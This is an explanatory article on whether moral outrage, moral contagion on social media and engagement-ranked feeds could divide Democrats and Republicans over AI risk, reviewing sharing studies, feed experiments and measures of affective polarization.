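# Moral outrage, media and party division over AI risk

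## What does it mean to say that outrage polarizes opinion about AI risk?

Moral outrage is anger at someone who seems to have done wrong, usually with blame or a wish to see them punished. It can lead people to punish offenders and to join campaigns for social change. Early research mostly studied it in small groups, but on social media an outburst can reach thousands of strangers. Critics have blamed outrage for spreading disinformation, silencing people and dividing America's political camps. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, noted that evidence for social media's part in this was still scarce when they began their study.

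Artificial intelligence entered the argument recently. In September 2026, after a series of hacks involving AI agents, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for more government oversight of their own industry. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, reported for the Associated Press that President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX", while likely Democratic presidential candidates quickly took them up. Six weeks later, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, described AI anxiety as a Democratic rallying cry for the next presidential election.

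The hypothesis that outrage polarizes opinion about AI risk means that angry, moralizing talk about AI helps push Democrats and Republicans toward different views of its dangers. "Outrage" and "polarizes" each cover several things that researchers measure separately.

### Outrage, moral language and moralization

To train software to detect outrage in tweets, Brady and colleagues used a three-part definition that human labellers could apply. A person is outraged if they are reacting to a perceived violation of their own morals, feel emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt, and blame someone or want to hold them responsible or punish them. Fear alone does not qualify. Someone frightened by the thought of an AI-designed virus becomes outraged on deciding that a company released the model recklessly. The difference matters for AI because much public unease about it may be plain fear, in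 which case a count of negative posts would overstate the outrage.

Many studies take the simpler approach of counting moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgment and an emotion. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, used two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words, and counted a word as moral-emotional if it appeared in both, as "hate" does. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, gives "evil", "shame" and "punish" as further examples. People share messages more often when they contain more of these words, a finding called moral contagion. The word count is only a rough measure of outrage, because some moral-emotional words express warm feelings and a sarcastic post can express fury without using any word from either list.

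Moralization is the slower process by which people come to treat a preference or a practical question as a matter of right and wrong. *Moralizing Consent*, a paper on a student-led campaign at university parties, distinguishes two forms of it. In moral recognition, someone who used to see smoking as a matter of taste comes to think it wrong. In moral amplification, someone who already thought it somewhat wrong comes to think it extremely wrong. Similarly, a reader who disliked AI-written prose for its style may come to think it wrong to publish any. In his introduction to *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), a guest essay by his student Oldemburgo de Mello, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht asserts that attitudes to AI in general have already moved from preference to good versus evil.

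*Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* summarizes research finding that once people moralize an attitude, it feels objectively true to them, gives rise to outrage and becomes harder to change. At the extreme, people show consequence insensitivity, holding to a moral judgment whatever the benefits or harms turn out to be. Someone who objects to AI in hospitals because it will kill patients should soften if trials show that it saves lives, but a consequence-insensitive objector would not. The paper also argues that people moralize health questions because they perceive harm. If the same is true of AI, a calm, accurate report of a serious danger could moralize the issue, and a study of angry wording would miss that effect.

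### Claims about danger, capability and welfare

Different kinds of claims about AI may provoke different reactions. Claims about AI danger concern harm, for example that an AI model could help a terrorist make a deadly virus. The most extreme of these concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Claims about AI capability concern what the systems can do, for example that a model can do an engineer's full day of programming in an afternoon.

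AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and, if so, how to treat them. One welfare claim, for example, is that users should not torment a chatbot, because it may be able to suffer. Psychologists often discuss such claims in terms of the moral circle, which *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes as an invisible boundary. Those inside it are moral patients, beings that can be treated fairly or unfairly. People who make welfare claims are asking others to include AI systems in the circle, or at least to consider it.

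Outrage needs someone to blame, and the three kinds of claim differ in whom people can blame. For a danger claim, it is usually the company that built the system. For a capability claim, there is nobody to blame until someone supplies a target, such as an executive whom critics accuse of faking a demonstration or planning to fire the engineers. For a welfare claim, it may be readers who have been rude to a chatbot, or people may get angry at the person making the claim for caring about software while people go hungry.

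### Alarm, sorting and dislike

The word "polarizes" is even less precise. The table shows several possible futures for an imaginary country with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and no independents, where half of each party's supporters initially tell a pollster they are concerned about AI risk. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. The last column shows how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other, on a scale from 0 to 100.

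| | Democrats concerned | Republicans concerned | Average | Party gap | Difference in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 40 degrees |
| Alarm without sorting | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 40 degrees |
| Sorting without more alarm | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points | 40 degrees |
| Alarm with some sorting | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points | 40 degrees |
| Agreement with more dislike | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 55 degrees |

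If outrage raises concern from 50% to 70% in both parties, it has made the country more alarmed about AI risk without polarizing opinion along party lines. If concern instead moves to 70% in one party and 30% in the other, the result is partisan sorting, a growing match between people's party and their view on an issue. The national average stays at 50%, so it doesn't show the change. The fourth row shows that a party gap can also open while both sides grow more worried, so a rising average does not rule out sorting.

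Sorting can happen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, 50 of them concerned. If 20 concerned Republicans become Democrats and 20 unconcerned Democrats become Republicans, 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans are then concerned. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina lists switching parties as one of three ways sorting can happen. People can also adopt their party's view, or older voters can die and be replaced by younger ones whose opinions are more consistent. The evidence he reviews suggests that people change their views more often than their party, though one study of abortion found the reverse. A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, can distinguish between these explanations, but a poll that questions a new sample each time cannot.

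Fiorina also insists that sorting is logically independent of polarization, by which he means the disappearance of the middle. In his example, each party starts with an ideological minority of 30%, and the independents are all moderates. If every moderate moves to one end and joins a party while the minorities stay at 30%, the public has polarized without sorting. If the moderates stay put and the two minorities swap parties, it has sorted without polarizing. In *America’s Polarized Public* (2013), a reply to Fiorina in The American Interest, Alan Abramowitz disputes the usefulness of this distinction. He calls the two processes sides of the same phenomenon and points out that sorting extends well beyond activists to most of the public. He may be right about the past forty years of American politics as a whole, but on a single new issue one could still happen without the other, and pollsters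 can easily check for both.

Affective polarization, the last row of the table, is the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it by asking respondents to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtracting the other party's rating from that of the respondent's own party. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mostly because people felt colder toward the other party. The case for measuring division by feeling instead of policy goes back to *Affect, Not Ideology*, by Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes.

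People can agree on an issue and still come to dislike each other more. In *I Disrespectfully Agree*, Mason (2015) compares a partisan to a sports fan, who gets angry when the team is threatened, however well it plays. She argues that Americans' political identities have lined up, so that liberals are now Democrats and conservatives Republicans, and that this alignment increases bias and anger even among people with moderate views. The same could happen with AI. Seven in ten supporters of each party might want strict rules for AI companies, but if Democrats blame Republicans for blocking the rules and Republicans blame Democrats for writing them badly, the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other could still widen.

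Some of the hostility in those thermometer readings may be cheerleading, since respondents face no consequences for their answers. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Fiorina imagines two friends drinking beer together at a baseball game, one in a Giants jersey and one in a Dodgers jersey. Each would probably give the other team's fans a zero.

### From an angry post to a party position

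With those terms in place, the hypothesis becomes a chain of five links:

1. Someone words a claim about AI in moral terms.
2. People share that version more than they would share a neutral one.
3. Feeds and social rewards amplify it, and encourage people to write more like it.
4. Other people meet the claim and change their view of AI.
5. The changed view attaches to a party.

To test the first link, researchers would draw a representative sample of posts and news items about AI and measure the share that expresses outrage. A large and growing share would support the link. The link would fail if nearly all the items were about practical questions, such as which chatbot to use or which stocks to buy, and few people saw the angry ones. The sample must not consist of viral posts, because angry posts may be overrepresented among them.

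To test whether moral wording makes a message spread, researchers have to hold everything else constant. In their 2017 study, Brady and colleagues counted the moral, emotional and moral-emotional words in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and estimated how the counts related to retweets after adjusting for other known influences. Each extra moral-emotional word was associated with roughly 20% more retweets. This design can't rule out that people use such words more when the news itself is more shareable. An experiment that randomly assigned people to see one of two wordings of the same AI claim, and recorded whether they shared it, would be more convincing. If the advantage disappeared there, or never appeared for AI at all, this step in the argument that outrage polarizes opinion would fail. It also matters who shares a post, because one that circulates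 only among people who already agree can change few minds.

Amplification covers what platforms and audiences do with those choices. Most large platforms use some engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by predicted clicks, likes, replies and shares. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarizes one account, the Motivation–Attention–Design model, in which people share moral-emotional posts to affirm their group, such posts attract attention, and likes and algorithms strengthen both tendencies. Brady and colleagues add that users might learn to be angrier by repeating what earned them likes (reinforcement learning) or by copying what seems normal among the accounts they follow (norm learning). Researchers can test the platform's part by assigning some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one, then comparing how much outrage each group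 sees. They can test the learning by following users over time to see whether likes for an outraged post come before more outrage, beyond the general tendency to post more after any praise. Finding no effect in either test would count heavily against this link.

A post can be shared more widely without persuading many more people. Suppose a neutral post reaches 1,000 people, an angry version reaches 1,200, and one in fifty readers of each changes their mind. The neutral post persuades 20 people and the angry one 24. The extra reach matters if it recurs across millions of posts, or if moral wording also persuades a larger fraction of readers. Whether it does is an open question that share counts can't answer. The right test is to randomly assign people to see a moral version, a neutral version or nothing, and ask for their views on AI again some weeks later. The link between moral wording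 and persuasion fails if the groups end up with similar views, or if the moral version moves people in the opposite direction from the one its author wanted.

Outrage may change people's views lastingly without dividing them by party. For the last step in the claim, that it does divide the parties, the party gap on an identically worded question has to widen over time, and widen most among the people who heard the most moralized talk about AI. A similar rise in concern in both parties would refute this step, however large the rise.

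Even if the gap between the parties widened, party cues could explain it instead of outrage. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may follow, and a president who calls AI warnings a hoax has sent an unusually prominent one. Fiorina concludes in a review that politicians and activists generally sort first, and that the attentive public takes note and sorts later. If AI follows that pattern, opinion could divide by party without angry posts, and the first four links would be true but irrelevant. Tappin and Mckay (2026) observe in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the influence of party cues varies dramatically from one context to another, so their strength is hard to predict. A gap that opens in the weeks after a leader speaks, and opens as much among people who rarely use social media as among heavy users,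 would point to the leader.

People who work on AI safety disagree about what would happen if a party took up the issue. The forum post *Preventing AI safety politicization* warns of a worst case in which one party comes to oppose all safety measures, leaving little hope of averting the dangers in the long run. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) responds to such worries by arguing that a party that adopts a popular cause improves its own image without harming the cause. It cites Trump's retreat on tariffs under intensely partisan criticism. In the table's terms, the first writer fears a move toward 70% and 30%, while garrison expects Republican concern to hold up after Democrats have claimed the issue.

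## Does moral and emotional language make messages spread further?

Political posts with more moral-emotional words get more shares on average, and experiments suggest that the wording is partly why. The effect is probably smaller than the 20% per word that researchers first reported, and varies considerably by topic. Some of the evidence is weaker than its huge sample sizes suggest, because the same statistical method can make letters of the alphabet look "contagious".

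### How researchers first measured it

Brady and colleagues used three word lists in 2017. The lists contain 316 purely moral words and word stems (such as "fair" and "racism"), 819 purely emotional ones ("panic", "fear") and only 72 moral-emotional ones ("shame", "disgust"), according to *How Real is Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks?* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2019), which reused them. The tweets came from about six weeks at the end of 2015 and contained an average of 0.23 moral-emotional words each, so at least three-quarters contained none.

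Retweet counts are extremely lopsided. Only 23% to 30% of the tweets, depending on the topic, got even one retweet, while a viral tweet can get 100,000. Brady and colleagues therefore used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary far more than their average would suggest. It models the logarithm of a tweet's expected retweets as a sum:

log(expected retweets) = a + b₁ × (moral-emotional words) + b₂ × (purely moral words) + b₃ × (purely emotional words) + adjustments

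The model adjusted for the account's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified it, and whether the tweet included a link, picture or video. Because the model adds terms on a logarithmic scale, each extra moral-emotional word multiplies the expected retweets by the same factor, e to the power b₁, called the incidence rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means the words make no difference to the prediction, 1.20 means 20% more retweets per word, and 0.90 means 10% fewer.

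Words that were both moral and emotional seemed to increase a tweet's spread the most. Each additional word of this kind was associated with 1.19 times as many retweets for tweets about gun control, 1.17 times as many for same-sex marriage and 1.24 times as many for climate change. Purely moral words made little difference (0.98, 0.99 and 1.04, respectively), and purely emotional words were associated with more retweets on only two of the topics (1.00, 1.15 and 1.08).

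These results cover moral emotion in general, both positive and negative. When Brady and colleagues separated the two, each negative moral-emotional word went with 31% more retweets of tweets about climate change, and each positive word with 3% more. For same-sex marriage, each positive word went with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer, at a time when most posts on the subject were celebratory. Angry tweets were also shared more when they were about climate change and less when they were about marriage. Sadness was the only emotion with a consistent relationship across all three topics, and it went with about 27% fewer retweets. The 2017 data therefore don't support a general rule that angrier posts spread further. They fit better with the idea that people share moral emotion that matches the mood of the conversation.

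### A smaller estimate from more data

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, publicly registered their plan and then repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages. The new ratio was 1.15. Hendrix, who covered an early version of the work in 2021, lists its topics: Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation, the budget standoff over Trump's border wall, the ban on transgender people in the military, the death of George Floyd, and pandemic masks.

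Brady and colleagues also combined all the data they could find, 27 studies from five labs with 4.8 million messages, and estimated a pooled ratio of 1.13 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.20). The original estimate is at the very top of that interval. The table shows what these ratios imply for a post that would average 100 shares with no moral-emotional words.

| Moral-emotional words | Bottom of the interval (1.06) | Pooled estimate (1.13) | 2017 estimate and top of the interval (1.20) |
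|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 106 | 113 | 120 |
| Two | 112 | 128 | 144 |
| Three | 119 | 144 | 173 |

The 2017 estimate and the pooled one differ by 29 shares for a message with three such words. The bottom row is less reliable than the others, because it depends on a third word helping as much as the first, and few tweets contain enough of these words to check that. The figures are also averages over a very uneven distribution, so someone whose posts usually get no shares will not notice a 13% increase.

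The interval describes uncertainty about the average across studies, so a particular topic need not fall within it, and several fall well outside it.

### The letters X, Y and Z

*Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) is the most serious challenge to these findings. The researchers reproduced the 2017 results from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections totalling 380,471 tweets. They also tested whether the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet predicted how often it was shared. Nobody thinks these letters make people share things, so a sound method should show no effect.

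| Subject of the tweets | Number of tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.89 |

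Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in two of the six collections, and the three letters did so in four. Burton and colleagues also compared how well the models fit, using a standard score that penalizes extra complexity. The model based on the letter count fit better than the one based on moral-emotional words in five collections, and better than the full model, with all three kinds of word, in two.

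The letters are probably a proxy for something else. For instance, a longer tweet contains more of every letter and may also say more that is worth sharing. But length can't be the whole explanation. Burton and colleagues reran each model up to 40 times on their three largest collections, varying whether they adjusted for factors such as tweet length and whether they included the 10, 100 or 1,000 most-shared tweets. The typical result for the letters was positive in all three collections. For moral-emotional words, it was positive for COVID-19 and the Mueller report but slightly negative for #MeToo, and some defensible versions of the analysis produced opposite results from the same tweets.

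The results from the 2017 data also depended on such choices. Without adjustments for factors such as followers and links, the ratio for gun control rose from 1.19 to 1.36, while the ratio for same-sex marriage fell from 1.17 to 1.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Epidemiologists have had similar trouble with this kind of analysis. Burton and colleagues cite work showing that standard regressions could make acne, headaches and height look contagious.

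### How far the 2025 work answers the critique

One part of the critique is that moral contagion appears in some datasets and not others. The 2025 paper answers this fairly well, and finding the effect in only two of six datasets was always less damaging than it sounds. The Brexit and Women's March datasets are small, and their 95% intervals (0.72 to 1.13 and 0.77 to 1.38) are wide enough to include the pooled estimate. The election dataset contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it could not show what separates a viral tweet from one that nobody shares. #MeToo is a real exception, and COVID-19 arguably is too, since its ratio dropped from 1.15 to 1.01 once Burton and colleagues made the same adjustments as in 2017. An average of 1.13 across 27 studies is easily compatible with a few such exceptions.

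However, an average depends on which topics go into it. When Burton and colleagues combined five collections of tweets for their 2019 paper, the ratio was 0.90, largely because 71% of the tweets came from the #MeToo collection.

Collecting more tweets does less to resolve the problem of the meaningless letters. If people use moral-emotional words more in tweets that would have spread anyway, a sample of five million tweets will have the same bias as a sample of 500,000, with a narrower interval around the wrong number. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing the results, but it does not make the chosen analysis correct. In the #MeToo tweets, the ratio for the letters X, Y and Z was 1.13, the same as the pooled ratio for moral-emotional words. The match is a coincidence, because one ratio is per letter and the other per word, but a meaningless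 feature can easily produce an effect of this size.

The 2025 paper also replaced the dictionaries with a language model, GPT-3.5, and again found that messages with more moral-emotional content were shared more. This matters because word lists can misjudge what people mean, and their accuracy depends on the material. Burton and colleagues found that the 2017 lists predicted human judgments of moral expression well in tweets related to #MeToo, but barely better than chance in a collection that contained hate speech. The pattern also appeared when a language model assessed whole messages, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the 72 dictionary entries.

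*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model, GPT-4.1-nano, to recode the three 2017 topics and the six collections in the table above. Moral content predicted significantly more retweets in seven of the nine, including #MeToo, with ratios as high as 3.73. These ratios are not comparable to the 1.13 for adding a word, because they are based on a model's judgment of a post's moral content, with the count of moral-emotional words held constant. The dictionary figures that Cheng and colleagues present for comparison also seem to mix two measures, since those for the 2017 topics match the old results for purely moral words. The project is still in progress, and its language model was only slightly better than the dictionaries at recognizing moral tweets (72% agreement with human labels, against 68% to 70%). Still, the results make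 it less likely that moral contagion is an artifact of crude word counting.

Even when researchers interpret tweets more accurately, they still can't separate the effect of the wording from the effects of the news itself or a platform's ranking system. Burton and colleagues therefore advised backing up correlations from social media with controlled experiments.

### Experiments on sharing

*Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,498 people, in which including moral-emotional expressions in political messages made participants more willing to share them. Because the researchers controlled the wording, this is better evidence that wording matters than several million extra tweets would be. The link with the letters X, Y and Z shows how easily a count can pick up other differences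 between tweets, a problem that experiments largely avoid.

The experiments measured what people said they would share rather than what they actually shared. On a real feed, the message would compete with other posts, and users might scroll past before noticing its wording. The results also cannot confirm the 13% figure, because an increase in stated willingness to share does not translate into a number of retweets. They make it likely that moral-emotional wording has some causal effect on sharing, but the size of that effect is unknown.

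Brady and Van Bavel also found that people who identified strongly with their party, or held more extreme political views, were more likely to share moral-emotional messages, even after accounting for how strongly participants felt about the issue. Participants saw partisans who shared such messages as more committed to their own side, but as less open-minded and less worthwhile for people on the other side to talk to.

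Brady and colleagues found a similar pattern in the tweets from 2015. They estimated users' politics from their follower networks, then separated retweets by people on the tweet author's side from retweets by the other side. The advantage of moral-emotional language was about 20% greater on the author's own side for gun control and about 34% greater for climate change. For same-sex marriage, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. In the climate debate, the difference between sides was also larger for conservatives than for liberals.

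If the same is true of AI, much of the extra audience for an angry post will already agree with its author. The post could still help turn an opinion into a sign of which side someone is on, because each side sees its own members repeating the message and the other side's members looking unreasonable.

### Views, likes and comments on YouTube

Most of this research counts retweets, and most of it uses American tweets. Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, studied 397,897 YouTube videos that seven Korean and 16 American news channels posted in 2024. They asked people to label the moral emotions in a sample of titles and thumbnail images, used some of the labels to train a model, and had the model rate all the videos. One category, "other-condemning", covers criticism of other people's morality. It is a much closer measure of outrage than a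 count of moral-emotional words. Other-condemning was the leading emotion category in 36% of the Korean videos and 26% of the American ones.

In Korea, videos with strong condemnation got about 4% more views than videos without it, 16% more likes and 73% more comments. In the United States, they got nearly twice as many views, 2.3 times as many likes and three times as many comments. Park and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds, because they compare a video that the model gave a 100% probability of being condemning with one that it gave a 0% probability. In both countries, the difference was smallest for views, which take little effort, and largest for comments.

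Other moral emotions did not have this effect. American videos that the model rated as most focused on people's suffering got about 8% fewer views and 42% fewer comments than those it rated as least focused on it. Praise also reduced all three measures in the United States. Based on these figures, a news channel covering an AI accident would get a livelier response by condemning the company than by showing the victims.

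The adjustments covered the channel, the date and the video's length, but not the video's subject. In America, the subjects that scored highest for condemnation included Donald Trump's hush money trial, and those that scored highest for praise included Jimmy Carter's funeral. People probably had more to argue about in comments on the trial, regardless of how a channel worded its title. The English labels are also somewhat noisy. Human raters agreed with one another only moderately, and the model was right about condemnation 83% of the time in a test. The direction of the American result seems believable, but a tripling of comments probably overstates the effect of condemnation alone.

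Comments also don't measure sharing, and some may come from people who are furious with the channel. Online activity doesn't always lead to action elsewhere, either. Dolan (2025) reports in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* that outrage draws attention to petitions but doesn't always get people to sign them.

### From gun control to AI

None of these researchers set out to measure moral contagion in posts about AI, so applying their results to AI is an inference, though a reasonable one, since the effect has appeared for subjects as different as guns and face masks. A provisional estimate for AI could be 13% more shares per moral-emotional word. The error bars should be wide, because even the statistically significant ratios in the six collections that Burton and colleagues analyzed range from 0.91 for #MeToo to 1.28 for the Mueller report.

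The effect may be smaller for AI. Brady and colleagues chose topics that already divided Americans, and in the later experiments strong partisans were the most eager to share. When people don't yet know which side their party is on, sharing an angry post does less to prove their loyalty. If people share partly to prove loyalty, moral contagion about AI should grow as the parties take sides. Polarization would then be one of its causes, so a correlation between the two would overstate how much outrage had added to polarization.

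Research on the Chinese platform Weibo in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* suggests that moral-emotional wording spreads widely when people blame individuals, but that the effect weakens or even reverses when the problem is structural. Angry wording may therefore help spread an accusation that a chief executive hid a failed safety test, but add little to a warning that competition pushes every company to cut corners. The same research found that in debates about gender-based violence, fear drove sharing and moral-emotional wording could backfire. Frightening claims about AI might likewise spread without any outrage.

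The 2017 dictionaries would be a poor tool for finding out. They treat "fear" and "panic" as purely emotional, but Burton and colleagues give "kill" as an example of a moral-emotional word. A calm forecast that AI could kill a million people would therefore score as moral-emotional, although it blames nobody. Researchers studying AI posts would do better to have people label a sample for fear and outrage separately, and check any software against those labels before counting shares.

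## How do feeds and social rewards amplify outrage?

Likes, ranked feeds and visible share counts all seem to increase the outrage that people post or see, mostly by small amounts. It is less clear whether the added outrage makes Democrats and Republicans dislike each other more. In one experiment, a week of extra hostile partisan posts made people feel slightly colder toward the other party, but in others, months without a ranked feed made no measurable difference. This research was on political posts in general, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

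### Learning from likes

The three-part definition of outrage comes from a project on whether people learn outrage from their audience. Brady and colleagues collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, totaling 12.7 million tweets. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger's violent removal from a United Airlines plane, which went viral.

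The researchers compared the likes and shares that a user's outraged tweets received on one day with how much outrage the user expressed the next, adjusting for the user's recent habits and the response to their other tweets. When likes and shares for outraged tweets doubled, users expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the following day.

Brady and colleagues argue that small effects can add up across a network, and that politicians may see much larger jumps in feedback. But the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so it probably doesn't keep compounding.

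Users also posted more outrage if the accounts around them were ideologically extreme, whatever their own politics. Likes had less influence on these users than on those in moderate networks, perhaps because they already knew that people in their network welcomed outrage. If most people who discuss AI online are still in politically mixed networks, likes could have a large influence on how much outrage they express.

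These patterns could also arise because people who enjoy outrage follow extreme accounts. To test cause and effect, the researchers ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. When three-quarters of the network's tweets were outraged, the odds were about five to one that a participant would choose the outraged tweet first. When outrage earned more likes, participants chose it more often over time, even if their network had been entirely neutral.

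In the second experiment, the researchers rewarded some participants for neutral tweets instead, and they learned to post those at least as readily as others learned to post outrage. Likes can evidently encourage calm posts as well as angry ones, depending on what the audience rewards. The experiments probably exaggerate how much likes change what people post, because the researchers told participants to pursue them. The researchers also measured only what people posted, and someone can learn to write angrily without feeling angrier.

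Moral-emotional posts bring another reward by making their writers look loyal to their own side, which helps their reputation. The posts also put opponents off, but a writer sees the likes from allies and may never notice the opponents who didn't reply. It is less certain whether people write such posts in order to look loyal. When Brady and Van Bavel briefly reminded participants of their political identity, the reminder had mixed effects on what they were willing to share.

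### What ranked feeds select

Engagement-based feeds can rank posts by more than predicted clicks and likes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Such a system can promote outrage without being able to detect it. If a user often replies to posts that infuriate them, the system will show them more of those posts, even if every reply is a complaint.

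Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

Users rated tweet authors' anger 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, and 0.75 higher when the tweets were political. Social scientists often call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The ranked tweets also contained more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and the political ones left readers feeling slightly worse about their opponents (0.17). Users' choices about whom to follow can't fully explain these differences, because the chronological feed reflected those choices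 too.

The ranked feed also didn't give people the political tweets they said they wanted. Users slightly preferred its tweets overall (0.06), but they rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's (0.18). Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile, almost entirely because it left out tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Giving people what they ask for might therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided.

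Finding out how a feed's selection of posts affects people takes an experiment, since an audit can only establish what the feed selects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw, or roughly 17 posts a day.

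The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds. Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group on a 100-degree feeling thermometer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that the effects differed between Democrats and Republicans. They equate the effects with three to four years of the long-term change in how Americans feel about the other party.

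The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling, so the true effects could be negligible or about twice as large as reported. The two effects are also oddly similar in size, given that the extension removed 91% of the hostile posts in one experiment and increased them by only 23% in the other. Participants reported more anger and sadness while scrolling the more hostile feed, but surveys after the experiment found no significant effect on their emotions.

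Piccardi and colleagues suggest that feeds amplify hostility because political posts of all kinds get more engagement than other posts. Hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones. Greater engagement with political posts can't fully explain why the 2023 audit found much angrier political tweets in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed.

This experiment measured hostility between parties, which overlaps only partly with outrage. A furious post about an AI company would probably show few of the eight features if it mentioned neither party. The results are therefore most relevant to what might happen once AI becomes a partisan subject.

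They may also not carry over to platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, where many people watch videos about AI. Yuan and Chang (2025), in *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, examined about two million TikToks and 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 election campaign. Moralized posts about abortion and immigration spread widely on TikTok, while posts about the economy did better on Instagram. Cryptocurrency posts appealed to loyalty and authority more strongly than posts on any other topic, and portrayed regulation as government overreach. Evidently, people can moralize a technical subject to oppose regulation as well as to demand it. Yuan and Chang can't say how much of the difference between the platforms is due to ranking, because their audiences differ as well as their algorithms.

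### Share counts as a sign of danger

Wide sharing of a post can provoke outrage as well as result from it. In *Moral Panics on Social Media Are Fueled by Signals of Virality*, Puryear, Vandello and Gray (2024) propose that people treat a high share count as a sign that a threat is serious, feel that society is in danger, and express outrage to punish whoever is responsible.

The first three of their eight studies covered 237,230 tweets about climate change, immigration and COVID-19. Replies to widely shared tweets were more likely to express outrage, even after adjusting for the original tweet's outrage, its style and its author's follower count. For each one-unit increase in the logarithm of retweets, the odds of an outraged reply were 5% higher for climate change, 1% higher for immigration and 7% higher for COVID-19. If the logarithms are natural, a tweet about climate change with 10,000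 retweets would have about 40% higher odds of drawing an outraged reply than one with 10.

Widely shared tweets may simply contain more upsetting news, so Puryear and colleagues also ran five experiments in which participants saw posts with made-up share counts, either high or low. The table shows how much the high counts raised participants' ratings on seven-point scales.

| What the posts contained | Participants | Rise in perceived danger | Rise in intention to express outrage |
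|---|---|---|---|
| Political opponents' opinions | 319 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Racist, sexist or anti-Muslim remarks | 102 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Similar remarks, or merely annoying ones | 189 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| An invented craze for making dogs dizzy | 396 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| A recommendation to inhale gasoline fumes | 493 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

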